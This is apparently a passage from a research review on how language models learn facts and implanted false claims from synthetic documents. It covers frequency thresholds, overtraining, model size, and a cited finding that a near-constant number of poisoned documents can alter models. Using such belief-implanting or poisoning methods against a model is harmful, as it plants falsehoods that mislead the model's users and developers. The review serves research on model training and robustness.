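One remedy is to teach fewer facts more often. When Gu and colleagues trained the model with 410 million weights on all 1.28 million biographies, it learned almost nothing. When they trained it on only half of them, it learned about 37% of the full set. When they kept 62.5%, each biography still appeared too rarely, and accuracy was near zero.

The researchers also added short lines giving a name, birth date and occupation to a collection of real Wikipedia biographies. When these lines added 30% to the length of the text, the model learned 20 times as many facts. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that a single wording teaches little a model can use, because the lines were added to varied text.

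Labelling useful text can help too. Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful passage, which cut the loss from junk from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The standard recipe for synthetic documents uses a similar masked marker, although Slocum and colleagues added it to limit stray mentions. A marker might help with both problems when a developer adds documents to pretraining, but neither experiment tested that.

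These thresholds matter little when a developer fine-tunes a large model on one claim that fills half of the text, but they matter more when the developer adds many rare facts to the pretraining of a small model. They also make small trial runs unreliable, because a mixture that teaches a small model nothing may work well on a larger one. A developer could wrongly conclude from such a trial that the documents were the problem.

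### Longer pretraining

A model can also get more general training before it is taught a concept. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. But after the researchers trained both checkpoints to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint was up to 3% worse at following them and about 2% worse on several general benchmarks. It did no better than one with half as much pretraining.

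To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, then either added random noise of a fixed size to the weights or fine-tuned all the models at the same learning rate. In both cases, the models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary web text.

They also analysed a two-layer linear network that learns a series of features, strongest first. If σₙ is the strength of the n-th feature, d is the width of the network and γ² is the variance of the noise, learning that feature changes the loss after the noise by at least

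(2dγ² − σₙ) σₙ

If 2dγ² is 2, learning a feature of strength 5 can lower the loss by as much as 15, but learning a feature of strength 1 raises it by at least 1. Each new feature adds to the damage that noise can do, and the later features are too weak to make up for it. The details a real model learns late in pretraining may be similar, although a real network is not linear.

When a concept is taught after pretraining, the same update does more damage to other abilities if the model has had more pretraining, which supports the idea that scale reduces control. Later fine-tuning can also disturb a concept taught during pretraining, so more pretraining could leave that concept easier to damage. This would count against the claim that larger corpora make concepts more durable. But Springer and colleagues measured general abilities, and single facts may behave differently.

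A lower learning rate in fine-tuning limits the damage to old abilities, but the model may also learn less of the new material. The outcome depends on how quickly the best fine-tuning learning rate falls as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, the old abilities and the new ability can both benefit from longer pretraining. If it falls slowly, the old abilities suffer, and if it doesn't fall at all, the new ability may suffer too.

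#### Does this apply to larger models?

Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in OLMo models with 7 billion weights after up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because those models were trained on far less text for their size. OLMo-1B began to get worse at about 2,500 tokens per weight, and the larger models reached only about 430. If this ratio is what matters, a model with 7 billion weights would begin to get worse at about 17.5 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, would be fairly close to that point. Marek and colleagues found that a small model with very heavy pretraining could not learn Spanish without getting worse at English, which fits this pattern.

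However, the real cause may be the falling learning rate rather than the number of tokens. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the problem to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate as pretraining goes on. The researchers added noise to the weights of checkpoints from five language models and measured how much the models' predictions changed. This sensitivity rose during training. For two of the models, the learning rate was held steady and lowered only near the end, so the effect of lowering it could be distinguished from the effect of more text. The researchers conclude that the falling rate causes the rise in sensitivity.

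If so, a developer has more options than the results on OLMo-1B suggest. They could fine-tune from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate falls, or change how they pretrain the model. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes pretraining methods that make a model less sensitive to later changes.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tests a simpler change, using stronger weight decay to pull the weights towards zero during pretraining. The researchers pretrained nine models with about a billion weights each, using three strengths of weight decay and three learning rates, then fine-tuned each on six sets of reasoning problems. Stronger decay gave better results after fine-tuning at every learning rate, and the best model before fine-tuning was not always the best afterwards.

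Longer pretraining can make a model harder to change without side effects. However, the evidence comes from models with about a billion weights or fewer, and the effect seems to depend on how the developer pretrains the model.

### More weights

Larger models can learn rarer facts. In the theory of Gu and colleagues, the more weights a model has, the less another bit of capacity is worth for web text, so a fact needs a smaller share of the text to compete. If the loss on web text falls with the number of weights M as M^(−α), the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to

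1 / M^(α+1)

The researchers fitted α to their web data and got 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. They measured an exponent of 1.152 from biographies of varying frequency. With the measured value, a model with ten times as many weights can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar trend in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears.

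Larger models are usually trained on larger corpora. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, the number of mentions a fact needs changes as M^(1−1.152), or M^(−0.152), so a model 20 times larger would need about two-thirds as many mentions. This roughly agrees with *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which reports that a near-constant number of documents was enough to change the behaviour of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the larger ones were trained on up to 20 times more ordinary text. A claim that contradicts the rest of the corpus may not follow this rule, because a larger corpus also contains more text against it.

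#### Belief and model size

Slocum and colleagues tested whether larger models resist implanted beliefs by teaching six claims of varying plausibility to Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 72 billion weights. Within each family, belief in the claims stayed level or rose with model size.

On open questions, scores changed fairly little with model size, but nearly all were already close to the maximum, so that test could hardly have shown an increase. On multiple-choice questions and the side-by-side comparison of both versions, measured belief in the false claims was stronger in larger models. The researchers suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning data.

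Llama 3 70B scored highest of these open models, possibly in part because the researchers developed their recipe on it. Model families usually scored similarly at similar sizes, but Gemma and Qwen 3 without its reasoning mode were sometimes about 20% lower on the two harder tests.

The method also worked very well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, where the full GPT-4.1 model took up the claims more strongly than its smaller versions. These results can't be added to the curve for the open models, because OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models and the researchers had to train them on chats instead of documents. The 92.4% belief rate that Mayne and colleagues found in a Qwen model with 397 billion weights can't be added either, because they used different claims and tests.

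Overall, the results give no sign that more capable models are harder to teach false claims through documents. This doesn't extend to every method, since putting facts in the prompt produced much less belief in a newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters than in the main model, which has 8 billion.

#### Side effects in a 3B and an 8B model

There is much less evidence on whether a larger model confines the concept better. One small, informal experiment trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights on 40,000 to 80,000 documents about each of three egregious claims. It used a truth probe to score the claim, 20 statements that the claim makes more likely, and 20 unrelated statements. The table gives scores before and after training for the cake claim and for a claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location.

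| Statements | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cake claim | 0.27 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.47 |
| Related to the cake claim | 0.48 to 0.75 | 0.47 to 0.45 |
| Mathematics claim | 0.68 to 0.89 | 0.40 to 0.94 |
| Related to the mathematics claim | 0.64 to 0.74 | 0.44 to 0.60 |

In the smaller model, each lesson spread to related statements but also changed the scores for unrelated ones. In the larger model, the scores for unrelated statements changed less, but only the mathematics claim clearly spread to related ones. The larger model therefore seems to give more control but less depth, the opposite of what the claim about scale predicts.

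The table suggests a simpler explanation for part of it. After training, the larger model's score for the cake claim was still below one half, so it had learned less that could affect related statements. When it learned the mathematics claim almost completely, its scores for related statements changed too. The third claim, about a newly discovered dwarf planet, is weak evidence either way because both models scored it above 0.8 before training.

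The larger model was less steady on one measure. The experiment also scored 40 simple statements that were plainly true or false. The gap between the average scores of the true and false statements shrank by about 0.08 in the smaller model, mostly because false statements scored higher, and by about 0.15 in the larger model, almost entirely because true statements scored lower. Training the larger model on mathematical reasoning, with no false claims, shrank its gap by 0.13, so the change of subject may have contributed as much as the falsehoods.

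These results can't establish a trend because they cover only two model sizes, three claims and 20 statements of each kind. They show that depth and control need to be measured separately at each size, because a model can be steadier on unrelated claims while separating truth from falsehood less well in general.

### Combinations that remain untested

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents for one model and the size of the model for one recipe. Nobody in this body of work has varied both together for a single claim. If larger models learn more from each document, 10,000 documents might teach a model with 70 billion weights as well as 40,000 teach one with 8 billion. The same corpus might also make the larger model bring up the claim more often where it isn't relevant. The comparison of model sizes can't show whether this happens, because it measured belief but not irrelevant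 mentions.

How model size affects durability is also unknown. This could be tested by teaching the cake claim to models of several sizes in one family until they believe it equally, giving them all the same later training, and comparing how much of the belief remains. Larger models have spare capacity, which should help them keep old material while learning new things, but they have also usually had more pretraining, which may make them more fragile.

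A researcher could test how longer pretraining affects taught concepts without pretraining a new model, since the OLMo-1B checkpoints are public. They could take the checkpoints saved after 1.5, 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens, train each on the same cake documents, and measure belief, stray mentions and damage to other abilities.

The largest gap in the research is on teaching facts to large models during pretraining. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* lists five works that mixed synthetic documents into pretraining or midtraining, and describes them all as attempts to teach values. Even Tice and colleagues' corpus was less than 4% as large as Llama 3 8B's. A single false claim in a corpus as large as Llama's would compete with all the ordinary text that contradicts it. Fine-tuning studies, where the claim makes up half of the text, don't show how many documents it would take to teach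 the claim in pretraining.
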